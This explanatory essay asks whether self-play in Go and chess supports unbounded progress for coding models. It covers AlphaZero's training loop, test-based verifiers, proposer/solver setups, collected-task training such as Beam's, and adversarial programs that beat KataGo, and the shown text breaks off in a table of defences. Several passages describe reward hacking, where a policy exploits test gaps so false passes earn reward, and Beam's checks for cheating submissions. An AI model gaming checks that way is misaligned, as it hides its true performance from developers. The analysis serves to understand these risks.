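# Self-play in games as a precedent for unbounded progress in coding

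## The argument from games to code

Self-play trains an AI system on experience it generates itself, either by playing against copies of itself or by setting its own tasks. The best-known results are from 2017, when DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained AlphaGo Zero on Go and then AlphaZero on Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess). Both programs started from the rules alone and became far stronger than any human player. Several research groups have since tried to do the same for computer programming. A computer can run a program and check the result, much as it can count the score in Go, so a model that practises on exercises it creates might improve in the same way, perhaps without limit.

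Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Go and chess have an automatic judge. The rules settle who won, at almost no cost and with no human opinion involved.
2. Self-play supplied as many games as the computers had time for, always against an opponent worth playing.
3. With that judge and that practice, programs went past the best human players.
4. Code has an automatic judge too, because a computer can run a program against tests.
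5. So practice on code should carry models past the best human programmers, and the stock of code and exercises that people have written should set no limit.

The first three steps are historical facts. Any flaw is in the fourth step or in the inference from it to the fifth, and we need to define a few terms to find it.

### A function and its tests

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) defines a reinforcement learning algorithm as one that learns to achieve a goal by trial and error. The algorithm trains a policy, which is the rule the system uses to pick its next action. In a Go program, the policy is a neural network that turns a board position into a move. In a language model, it turns the text so far into the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Training adjusts the policy to increase the reward, a number such as 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A verifier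 is anything that automatically checks whether a result is right.

Suppose the task is to write a function, `median`, that takes a list of numbers and returns the middle value. A programmer writes three tests:

- `median([7])` should return 7
- `median([3, 1, 2])` should return 2
- `median([9, 4, 4, 8, 1])` should return 4

The three lists together make a very small test suite. The model writes, say, eight different programs. The verifier runs each program on the three lists and gives a reward of 1 if all three answers are right and 0 otherwise. Training then adjusts the network so that programs like the successful ones become more likely. If three of the eight pass, the solve rate s is 3/8. The solve rate matters because the policy learns from differences in reward between attempts, and there are none when all eight fail or all eight pass. The variance of the reward is s(1 − s), which is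 zero when s is 0 or 1 and largest when s is one half.

Suppose one of the eight programs sorts the list and returns the middle element. It passes all three tests because every list in them has an odd length. Given `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, it returns 3, but the median is 2.5. This is a false pass, and it earns the same reward as a correct program.

Self-play on code also needs a source of exercises. One model usually acts as both the proposer, which sets the task, and the solver, which attempts it. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a model that sets its own coding exercises this way. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a model that breaks and then repairs real repositories (stores of software projects' files and their history).

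Go is a zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, but the game between proposer and solver is not. If the proposer gained whatever the solver lost, its best strategy would be to set impossible tasks, and the solver would learn nothing. Both groups therefore reward the proposer only for tasks that the solver sometimes solves and sometimes fails.

### Who makes the argument, and who doubts it

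David Silver led reinforcement learning at DeepMind and worked on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton is a pioneer of the field. In a joint essay, they write that models have learned nearly all they can from human data in several important fields, including coding. They say that most of the sources good enough to improve a strong model have been used up or soon will be. A fixed procedure for generating more data helps only for a while, because the model outgrows it. Human grading also limits progress, in their view, because a model rewarded according to an expert's opinion of its answer cannot discover a strategy that the expert undervalues. They want rewards to come from the environment instead, and a test that code either passes or fails looks like a good candidate.

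The standard illustration is the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Fortune's AI editor, Jeremy Kahn (2026), recounts in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* that expert commentators took the move for a mistake, but it later proved to be a key to the win. Human graders might well have marked it down.

Both coding groups compare their own work to AlphaZero. Zhao and colleagues say that their method, like AlphaZero, needs no human supervision, and they worry that a system smarter than people would learn little from tasks set by humans. They write that their cycle of proposing and solving tasks "can be repeated indefinitely". Wei and colleagues, most of them at Meta, call the reliance on human-curated data and environments "a fundamental barrier to superintelligence". They think agents that learn from such material mainly "replay and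 refine human software development traces".

Investors have backed the general idea. Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to run a London company, Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. The British government's fund, Sovereign AI (2026), is among the backers. But Ineffable's approach differs from that of the coding groups. Two of its investors, Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe a system with "No pre-training" that is to discover everything through its own experience. AlphaZero also started from random weights, whereas Absolute Zero and Self-play SWE-RL both start from a language model already trained on a vast amount of human text and code. In the coding work, "zero data" is therefore the much weaker claim that training uses no *further*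 human data.

Wei and colleagues themselves find it implausible that self-play can go very far with almost no outside material. They imagine a person who can interact only with a Python interpreter, the program that runs Python code. This person could learn every intricacy of the language and still know nothing of what real codebases contain, because that can't be deduced from the rules of Python. The comparison with Go seems to fail here. The rules of Go define the whole subject, so someone with only a board and the rules could in principle work out everything there is to know about it, whereas nobody could work out from Python what a payroll system has to do. Wei and colleagues respond by giving their model real repositories to work in.

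Silver and Sutton themselves caution that agents like AlphaZero mastered "closed problems with singular, precisely defined rewards" but never made the leap to open-ended ones. Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, the two call synthetic data "a big mistake" and argue that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator. It is unclear how far the criticism of synthetic data applies to self-play, where the data at least change as the learner does. The point about simulators applies more directly, because a sandboxed repository with a test suite is a simulator of software work that leaves out the users.

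### What "unbounded" can mean

People in this debate use "unbounded", or words like it, for three different things.

One claim drawn from self-play in games is that human data did not limit how much practice a system could get, because the system generated its own. This does not determine how good the system gets, since a model could generate all of its own exercises and still stop improving after a day.

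Another sense of "unbounded" is that performance still improves as compute grows. Researchers measure this by plotting scores against the amount of training and checking whether the curve has flattened by the last point. Silver and Sutton credit AlphaZero with "potentially unlimited scalability" in this sense, as its network, experience and thinking time grew. The word "potentially" is needed because a curve that is still climbing at its last point can level off just after it.

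The strongest meaning of "unbounded" is that progress has no ceiling. Silver's reported aim of "an endlessly learning superintelligence", which Kahn attributes to a person familiar with his thinking, fits this meaning. The phrase "repeated indefinitely" does not imply it, since a loop can run forever while the gains shrink towards nothing. No finite experiment could establish that progress has no ceiling, and board games are an odd precedent for the claim. Go and chess are finite, so every position has a best achievable result and perfect play exists, however far above human play it may be. Programming could well have more room for improvement, because people can always ask for a harder program, but AlphaZero's record adds nothing to that argument.

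### Three conditions that games met

Three features of board games seem to have helped self-play work so well, and code does not obviously share any of them.

Self-play in games had an exact judge. The rules of Go determine who won a finished game, and no player can lose and still collect the reward for winning. Tests check only a sample of a program's behaviour, as the `median` example shows, and a policy under training will find whatever they miss. When the judge is inexact, the reward keeps rising while the programs get no better, so the failure is hard to see from inside the training run.

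Self-play keeps games at the right difficulty because the opponent is a copy of the current player. The two are about equally good, so games stay close and the results stay informative. When the player improves, so does the copy, and nobody has to design a harder exercise. A coding task doesn't get harder as the solver improves, so something else has to keep the solve rate away from 0 and 1, either a proposer with a well-designed reward or people who keep finding new tasks.

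Finally, AlphaZero practised the same task it was meant to do well, which was winning at chess. A programming model may practise on small puzzles, or on bugs it planted itself, while its users want it to carry out vague requests in large, untidy codebases. Even with an exact judge and tasks of ideal difficulty, the model may get better at something nobody needs. This risk is especially high when tasks are self-set, because the proposer's reward depends on how hard a task is for the solver and need not depend on whether anyone would want it done.

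### Training on collected tasks

Self-play is not the usual meaning of reinforcement learning on code. In the ordinary kind, developers gather a set of tasks first and the model trains on them. Zhao and colleagues write the quantity to maximise as

J(θ) = E[ r(y, y\*) ], with (x, y\*) drawn from D and y drawn from π_θ(· | x).

Here θ stands for the network's weights, π_θ for the policy, x for a task, y for the model's answer, y\* for the reference answer and r for the reward. With code, tests usually take the place of y\*. D is the collection of tasks, which comes from outside and stays fixed while θ changes, but in self-play the policy itself generates the tasks, so D changes whenever θ does.

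Beam, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) from the American company Reflection AI, is a recent example of the ordinary kind. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes mostly a huge amount of collecting and checking. One might have expected self-play, since some of Silver's former colleagues on AlphaGo and AlphaZero founded the company, according to Kahn.

Its software engineering tasks came from outside vendors, seven open datasets and repositories that Reflection mined itself. For each mined task, an AI agent took a project as it stood before a real change, rebuilt the environment needed to run it, and wrote a verifier. Reflection kept the task only if the project failed the verifier before the change and passed it afterward. Other agents created more tasks by removing a substantial feature and its tests from a working project and asking for the feature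 to be restored.

Much of the remaining work went into auditing how solutions were judged, which the rules of Go don't require. One AI reviewer looked for tests that rejected reasonable solutions because the task description was ambiguous. Another wrote incomplete or wrong solutions and tried to get them past the tests. During training, another model inspected submissions that had passed, and those it classed as cheating received no reward.

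Reflection also filtered tasks by difficulty. It removed software tasks that a reference model solved reliably. From a separate set of command-line tasks, it removed those that a strong model failed in every one of a fixed number of attempts. The second filter removes broken tasks, but it also limits the difficulty of the remaining tasks to roughly what that strong model can solve.

Even so, Reflection saw "no sign of a plateau" as it increased the compute for reinforcement learning, in a run of more than 100 million attempts over four weeks. In *GLM-5* (2026), the Chinese company Z.ai describes building more than 10,000 checkable environments, in nine programming languages, from real issues (bug reports and requests) and the changes that resolved them. Xiaomi reports in its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) that more compute on coding-agent tasks improved coding, and also mathematics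 and general reasoning. Collected tasks can therefore produce a curve that is still rising, so such a curve is not in itself evidence for self-play. Advocates of self-play can answer that the collecting will eventually become unsustainable, but that is a forecast, which these curves neither confirm nor refute.

Beam's removed-feature tasks come close to self-play because an AI agent made them, but they differ in how the tasks change as the model improves. Reflection ran its synthetic command-line tasks through training, found some too easy or open to cheating, and revised the prompts and quality checks that produced them. Wei and colleagues object to task generators that don't account for the model being trained. Their system adjusts tasks within the training run itself by basing the proposer's reward on how often the current solver succeeds.

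## AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

In Go and chess self-play, the opponent improves with the player, so nobody has to adjust the difficulty of the practice. DeepMind could therefore build its training loop from little more than the rules of the game, a neural network and a search procedure.

### The 2016 program and its human games

The program that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 learned from human games as well as self-play. In *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (2026), Sarah Dean of Cornell University describes how DeepMind first trained a network to imitate about 30 million moves by strong players on an online Go server. This network won only 11% of its games against Pachi, an open-source Go program. DeepMind then had it play over a million games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Training made moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely, and the win rate against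 Pachi rose to 85%. A separate network learned to predict the winner from a given position, using 30 million games of self-play.

Neither network was superhuman by itself. The program also searched ahead at every move, using the imitation network to suggest moves and the other network to evaluate the resulting positions. The famous 37th move shows why the search mattered. The imitation network estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a strong human would play it, but the search chose it anyway. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) reported that AlphaGo, with all these parts combined, won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs and beat the European champion 5–0.

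This version of AlphaGo was still first trained on human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues argue in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that expert data are expensive and may limit how well any system that learns from them can perform. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games.

### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero has a single network with weights θ. Its input is a position s, meaning the current board and the seven before it. Its output is a pair, (p, v) = f_θ(s). Here p is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move, and v is a number between −1 and 1 that estimates the result for the player about to move. Training repeats four steps:

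1. In each position, a tree search guided by the network produces a better list of move probabilities, π.
2. The program picks its move according to π, playing both sides, until the game ends.
3. The rules give the result z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. The program stores every position with its π and with z from the point of view of the player to move.
4. An optimiser adjusts θ to reduce the loss

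l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² is the squared error of the predicted result. The term −πᵀ log p measures how far the network's move probabilities are from those of the search, and is smallest when p equals π. The last term, with c = 0.0001, discourages large weights. The network plays better with search than without it, and training teaches it to imitate that stronger play. The adjusted network then guides the searches in the next batch of games, so those searches start from better guesses.

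The search itself builds a tree of possible continuations. For each move a in a position s, it keeps the network's probability P(s, a), a count N(s, a) of how often it has tried the move, and the average value Q(s, a) of the positions that followed. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest

Q(s, a) + U(s, a), where U(s, a) = c_puct · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a)).

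Q favours moves that have turned out well so far. U is a bonus that is larger for moves to which the network gives a high probability, and it shrinks as the search visits a move more often. The constant c_puct sets the balance between the two. When a simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates it, and the search averages that value into the Q of every move on the path. After 1,600 simulations, the search returns π in proportion to N(s, a)^(1/τ). The "temperature" τ is 1 for the first 30 moves of a training game, so the program varies its openings. After that τ is close to 0, and the program plays the move with the most visits. It also mixes random noise into the probabilities at the root of the tree, so that the search may try even unpromising moves.

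All of this depends on a perfect copy of the rules. The search can compute exactly which position follows each move, and it can score any game it plays to the end. Even in Go, exact scoring took some care. The usual human scoring rules don't give a definite result if play stops before the players have settled the boundaries of their territory, so Silver and colleagues trained with the fully explicit Tromp-Taylor rules. They also had the program resign hopeless games to save computation. To check for mistaken resignations, they played a tenth of the games to the end, and they set the resignation threshold so that the program could have won fewer than 5% of the games it resigned.

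AlphaZero uses the same loop as AlphaGo Zero, with fewer features specific to Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero allows for draws, no longer exploits the symmetry of the Go board, and uses the same search settings for chess, shogi and Go, apart from the amount of exploration noise.

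### Ten simulations on one position

A small example shows how the search improves on the network. Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Move A looks natural, but the opponent has a strong reply, which affects the network's evaluations only for the positions that follow. For simplicity, assume every simulation through A returns −0.2, every one through B returns 0.4 and every one through C returns 0, with c_puct = 1.

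Before the first simulation there are no visits, so the formula gives zero for all three moves. Let the tie go to A, the most probable. From then on, the search compares Q + U. These are the values in some of the next simulations:

| Simulation | A | B | C | Move followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | B |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.14 | B |
| 7 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.24 | A |
| 8 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.26 | B |
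| 10 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.30 | B |

After ten simulations, the search has followed A twice, B eight times and C not at all, so π = (0.2, 0.8, 0). A player choosing moves with the network's own probabilities would average 0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0 = 0, while a player using π would average 0.28. This improvement comes from evaluating the positions that follow, without anyone labelling B as the better move.

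Training then moves the network's probabilities p towards the search probabilities π. The term −πᵀ log p is about 1.07 for the original probabilities and would fall to 0.50 if p matched π. If the network had predicted v = 0.1 and the player won, the squared error would be (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81, so training would raise v as well. The next time a similar position comes up, the search starts by favouring B and can use its simulations on finer questions. The search also eventually tries move C, because C's bonus grows with the total number of visits. In this example, C gets its first trial on the 24th simulation.

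The improvement depends on the network evaluating the later positions more accurately than it predicted the move. At the start of training its evaluations are random, and only finished games provide reliable information. The easiest positions to learn are presumably those near the end, where the result is almost settled. Accurate evaluations there improve the search a few moves earlier, and so on back towards the opening.

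Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo from scratch, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had always found it mysterious how a ten-layer network could stand in for such a deep search. The final AlphaGo Zero network only partly replaces search. On the Elo scale, a measure of playing strength, a gap of 200 points means the stronger player wins about 75% of the time. Silver and colleagues rated the complete program at 5,185. The same network, playing its most probable move without search, rated 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion in 2015.

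### What an equal opponent provides

A player that faces a copy of itself wins about half its games, and results are most informative at that win rate. The result of an even game carries one bit of information, compared with about 0.08 bits against an opponent the player beats 99 times out of 100. Most of the computing spent on games against that opponent would be wasted.

Silver and colleagues published sample games from different stages of training that show the program improving. After three hours, it captured stones greedily, like a human beginner. By 19 hours it had learned the basics of territory and influence, and at 70 hours it played a complicated game with several simultaneous battles, in which White won the game by half a point.

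It is less obvious that beating oneself should help against anybody else. The reason lies in the mathematics of two-player zero-sum games. Let f(x, y) be the average result of strategy x against strategy y when each takes both colours equally often. Because the game is zero-sum, f(x, y) = −f(y, x), and any strategy averages f(x, x) = 0 against itself. An equilibrium strategy x\* is one that no opponent can exploit, so that no y does better against x\* than x\* does:

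f(y, x\*) ≤ f(x\*, x\*) = 0 for every y.

Reversing the sign gives f(x\*, y) ≥ 0 for every y, so a player at equilibrium cannot lose on average to any opponent, including those it has never played. If self-play reaches a strategy that no alternative beats, it has found such a player without any human games. This guarantee doesn't carry over to a proposer and a solver of coding tasks, because their exchange is not zero-sum.

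The guarantee holds only at equilibrium, which training may not reach. A network can be very strong and still be some distance from equilibrium, as researchers later found when they trained programs specifically to beat the Go program KataGo.

### Going round in circles

Self-play can fail to converge, as rock-paper-scissors shows. Suppose the current player always chooses rock. Training finds the strategy that beats it, always choosing paper. The next round finds scissors, and the one after that finds rock again. Each version beats its predecessor in every game, yet after three rounds the player is back where it started. This procedure never finds the equilibrium strategy, which is to choose each option a third of the time.

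A rating based only on matches between successive versions would rise at every step of this circle, so measuring progress requires outside opponents. Silver and colleagues tied their ratings to the matches against Fan Hui, the European champion, and Lee Sedol, because the ratings would otherwise be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias".

Go also has cycles of strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proves that Go has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In the proof, two players use their first stones as a code to identify themselves, each placing stones only on its own half of the board. They then consult an agreed table to see which of them should win, and the other resigns. The table can assign wins in any way, so it can arrange all the players in a single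 cycle.

Czarnecki and colleagues explain why self-play often works by picturing a game's strategies as a spinning top. Height represents general skill, and width represents the variety of strategies at that level that beat one another in cycles. At the bottom are the few strategies that lose to everything. The middle is wide and can contain very large cycles. Towards the top there are fewer distinct ways to play well, so a new strategy that beats the current one is more likely to be better in general.

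On this account, a system has less trouble with cycles if it starts at a high level of skill, which can come from search, a suitable network architecture or imitation of humans. A system that starts with less skill needs a varied population of opponents, so that it can't improve just by exploiting the habits of one. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II, trained against past agents and against "exploiters", which were agents trained to find weaknesses.

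To test the picture, Czarnecki and colleagues typically sampled about 1,000 strategies per game, mostly by running search programs at different depths, and played them against one another. All nine real games they studied showed the spinning-top shape. They then simulated training by starting from the weakest strategies and repeatedly replacing the oldest member of the population with the weakest strategy that beat the population on average. In the real games, small populations cycled, but populations above a critical size reached the best strategies in almost every experiment. In the Disc game, an artificial game built around cycles, no population was large enough.

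The evidence supports the general idea better than it explains AlphaGo Zero. The experiments used Go on a 3 × 3 board, and the critical population size for the full game cannot practically be calculated. The simulated learner was also deliberately poor, always taking the smallest available improvement. AlphaGo Zero had only its current best player as an opponent, yet Silver and colleagues saw smooth learning without the oscillations that earlier work had led them to expect. Its search may well have put it high enough on the spinning top from the start, as the theory suggests, but they did not test this by running the same training without search.

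### The runs and the matches

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice, first with a network of 20 blocks of layers and then with one of 40. It trained AlphaZero separately for each game.

| Run | Training time | Self-play games | Simulations per move | Match result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 20 blocks | about 3 days | 4.9 million | 1,600 | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 blocks | about 40 days | 29 million | 1,600 | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
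| AlphaZero, chess | 9 hours | 44 million | 800 | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses against Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | 800 | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
| AlphaZero, Go | 34 hours | 21 million | 800 | 60–40 against the 20-block AlphaGo Zero |

AlphaGo Lee is the version that beat Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Master, a later version, won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. Stockfish and Elmo were champion chess and shogi programs that relied on evaluation methods people had refined by hand.

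The self-play did not depend on human games. The first AlphaGo trained on 30 million human moves, or about 200,000 games at Dean's figure of about 150 moves a game. The smaller AlphaGo Zero run alone produced about 25 times as many games, and DeepMind could have produced more. If "unbounded" means that human data do not limit the amount of practice, these runs are a clear example.

Training on human games can also limit how strong a player becomes. Silver and colleagues trained a second network, with the same architecture as AlphaGo Zero's, to predict moves in human games. It predicted professionals' moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did (54.3% against 49.0%), but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training.

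The 100–0 score is harder to interpret because the absence of human data was only one of several changes. In a separate comparison of networks trained on the same AlphaGo Zero games, Silver and colleagues found that a newer type of network added over 600 Elo points and that merging the two networks into one added about 600 more. In the final ratings, AlphaGo Lee was 1,446 points behind the 40-block AlphaGo Zero, so better network design could account for a large part of that gap. AlphaGo Master, which lost 89–11, is a closer comparison because it used the same network architecture and learning algorithm but started from human games. However, it also had hand-designed inputs and a slightly different search.

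AlphaZero learned chess in nine hours because 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, called TPUs, played the training games in parallel. A single chip would have needed about five years for chess and about 19 for Go. In the matches, AlphaZero ran on four TPUs and Stockfish on 64 processor threads, and each had a minute per move. The hardware differed so much that the score compares two complete systems rather than two algorithms on equal terms. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million, so it did not win by brute force.

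### What the rating curves show

AlphaZero improved very quickly at first. According to Silver and colleagues, it passed Elmo in under two hours, Stockfish in four and AlphaGo Lee in eight, each time less than halfway through the 700,000 training steps. Most of the later training improved its ratings comparatively little. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that AlphaZero's final margin over the previous best program was larger in shogi than in chess, and that it only slightly outperformed AlphaGo Zero in Go.

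A flat curve can have several causes. A network of fixed size may have reached the limit of what it can represent. DeepMind also cut the learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the network, from 0.2 to 0.0002 during the run, and that alone produces some flattening. In chess, strong players draw so often that even a real improvement changes the rating only a little. One curve per game is not enough to separate these effects.

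The 40-block AlphaGo Zero at least shows that the method can improve past the level where one run plateaus. With a larger network and about six times as many games, it became stronger than AlphaGo Master. But DeepMind increased the network size and the amount of training together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. AlphaZero's Go matches don't help answer this question, because they were against the smaller AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero trained for about a hundredth as long as the strongest version of AlphaGo Zero, and Silver and colleagues chose not to repeat the longer training.

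AlphaZero also improved with more thinking time during play, and it gained more from the extra time than Stockfish or Elmo did over the range that Silver and colleagues tested. Results like this are behind Silver and Sutton's phrase "potentially unlimited scalability", and they are evidence that performance kept rising with compute. But the range was finite, and the gains came separately from longer training, larger networks and deeper search.

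Much of the progress also came from researchers replacing the network architecture, merging the two networks and simplifying the search. Changes to the method were also important to later successes. AlphaGo Zero's approach applies most directly to games where both sides see everything, but Stratego players hide the identity of their pieces from each other. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) describes Ataraxos, a program from four American universities that beat the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer 15–1, with four draws. It learned from 163 million games against itself, but it also needed a second network to estimate what the hidden pieces are, which running AlphaZero's loop for longer would not have produced.

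A July 2026 match suggests that Go programs are far ahead of the best human players, but that a modest head start can close the gap. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo 2–1 after receiving a two-stone handicap, according to 观察者网 (Guancha), in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). 羊城晚报 (Yangcheng Evening News), in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), values the handicap at about 17 points, in a game that strong players often win by one or two. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during Shin's turns, while Shin had five hours per game. Before the match, most observers thought even one win would be a success for Shin.

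Outside games, the same family of methods has brought smaller gains. According to Dean, MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns to plan without being given the rules, improved one part of YouTube's video compression by about 4% and memory allocation on chips by a similar amount. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, sees AlphaGo as the signal that DeepMind had the techniques to begin work on real scientific problems. A 4% saving may be very valuable in a system that engineers have already tuned for years, but it is a very different kind of result from surpassing every human player in three days.

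### The ceiling of a finite game

However much compute a chess or Go program has, its results have an upper limit. A game of either kind must end, given suitable rules about repetition and length. AlphaGo Zero's training games, for instance, stopped after at most 722 moves. One can therefore work backwards from the finished games. If the game is over at position s, its value V(s) is the result under the rules. Otherwise

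V(s) = max over moves a of −V(s_a),

where s_a is the position after move a, and the minus sign is there because the opponent moves next. Repeating this back to the empty board gives the result of perfect play, and no player can do better than that against a perfect opponent.

Researchers have solved tic-tac-toe and checkers. Chess is too large to solve, although experts generally believe that perfect play leads to a draw. Dean puts the full game tree for Go at about 10^360 positions, far more than the estimated 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Perfect play sets a ceiling in both chess and Go, but nobody knows how far below it the best programs are.

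This ceiling limits a program's results against a perfect opponent, but not how heavily it can beat a flawed one. Perfect play guarantees at least the game's theoretical result, but a program that exploits a particular opponent's mistakes may win more often than a perfect player would. Elo ratings depend on the opponents, so the ceiling doesn't directly set a maximum rating.

AlphaZero's record supports the claims that practice can continue without human data and that more compute brings further improvement over the range DeepMind tried. It cannot support the claim that progress has no ceiling, because play in Go and chess cannot get better than perfect. At that point, the results of self-play would no longer provide a training signal. If chess is a draw under perfect play, two perfect copies would draw every game, and the outcome z would always be 0. Go as DeepMind played it has no draws,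 but the same colour would win every game between perfect copies, so the results would be just as predictable.

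## KataGo and the programs that beat it

KataGo shows how far from equilibrium a superhuman program can be. This open-source Go program follows AlphaZero's training loop. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that it learns only from games against itself. After 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors (GPUs), it was stronger than ELF OpenGo, an earlier program of the same type that had needed thousands of GPUs for two weeks. Wu, KataGo's developer, also gave the network some hand-made inputs about Go tactics, so it is a slightly less pure case of self-play learning than AlphaGo Zero.

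Training continued for years on volunteers' computers. Wang, Gleave and colleagues estimated in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) that KataGo, with 512 simulations per move, had reached a rating more than 600 Elo points above the best human player's. A player with a 600-point lead wins about 97% of games. They then trained a program that beat KataGo almost every time, although human beginners could beat the new program.

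### Training against a single opponent

The attacking program, or adversary, used a modified version of AlphaZero's loop. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of a copy of itself, and it learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. AlphaZero's search uses one network to predict both players' moves, but the adversary's search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. Wang and colleagues let the adversary run that network on any position but not read its weights.

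A network with random weights loses every game to KataGo and so learns little from the results. Wang and colleagues therefore started their adversary against an early, weak version of KataGo. Whenever the adversary won often enough, they moved it to a later version, and eventually they increased the amount of search KataGo used. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo and less than 2% as many games.

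Their first adversary exploited the scoring rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The adversary left a few stray stones inside KataGo's territory, which stopped that territory from counting under the Tromp-Taylor rules. KataGo, playing without search, passed anyway, and the adversary then passed and won. This worked in 99.9% of games. KataGo had trained on variants of these rules, so the trick did not depend on unfamiliar scoring. Wang and colleagues blocked it with a hand-written restriction on passing. They then trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it found a more serious weakness.

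### The ring of stones

In Go, neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. The new adversary won by capturing one very large group, in three stages:

1. It placed a small group that looked doomed. KataGo surrounded it, and the surrounding stones joined up into a ring.
2. It slowly surrounded the ring from outside, while KataGo played elsewhere.
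3. It filled the ring's remaining liberties and captured the whole ring, which was enough to win the game.

In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, the adversary began the small group on move 20 and started to surround the ring on move 74. KataGo could still have saved the ring until move 189, with moves that someone with a few months' experience might have found. In such games KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the very last move.

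Wu hypothesises that the network counts liberties by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring, the information would return to where it started, and the network would count the same liberties again. It might then evaluate a ring with two liberties as if it were as safe as a group with six. Wang and colleagues found some support for this when they broke a ring by swapping the colours of a few stones, without changing who was winning or which move was best. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions completely differently. This shows that the ring shape matters, but it doesn't show that double counting is the reason.

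### More search and other programs

Search ought to help, because a program that looks far enough ahead will see the capture. The adversary's win rate did fall as KataGo searched more, but slowly:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None (network only) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The adversary used only 600 simulations per move throughout. The last two rates rest on 50 games each, so they are uncertain by more than ten percentage points. At 10 million simulations, a move takes over an hour on good consumer hardware. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion simulations on each of five positions where it had made its losing mistake, and it chose a losing move in all five.

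The search relies on the network to evaluate the positions it reaches, and nearly all of those positions contain the same misjudged ring until the capture is close. After training against versions of KataGo that searched more, the adversary also learned to set traps in which the decisive mistake came about eight moves before the capture instead of about six.

Other Go programs shared the weakness. Without further training, the adversary beat Leela Zero in 6.1% of games and ELF OpenGo in 3.5%. Those rates are low, but even the best humans almost never beat either program, and the adversary still chose its moves as if it were playing KataGo.

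Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's authors, learned the method by studying the adversary's games and then used it without computer help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the online server KGS, and also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. A professional with that head start would be virtually certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used the method against several leading programs.

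The adversary played Go badly. An author who was a Go novice beat it, and it reached a rank of only about 17 kyu on KGS, a beginner's level. So novices can beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. Czarnecki and colleagues' spinning top model suggests that such cycles become rarer as skill increases, but this one includes a program far above human level. Their experiments sampled players of varying general strength, and this adversary is too weak at ordinary Go to turn up in a sample of good players.

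### Attempts to repair it

From December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with rings, many of them set up by hand. Within months the original adversary had almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired KataGo, and it won 47% of games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, still by capturing rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was Wu's, which by then had run for much longer and covered more positions. For the second, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained a new adversary against the updated KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. For the third, they trained a new Go program from scratch using a transformer, the type of network behind language models. KataGo and the other vulnerable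 programs used convolutional networks, which build up their view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suggested that this might cause the problem.

New adversaries beat all three:

| Defence | New adversary's method | Defender's simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
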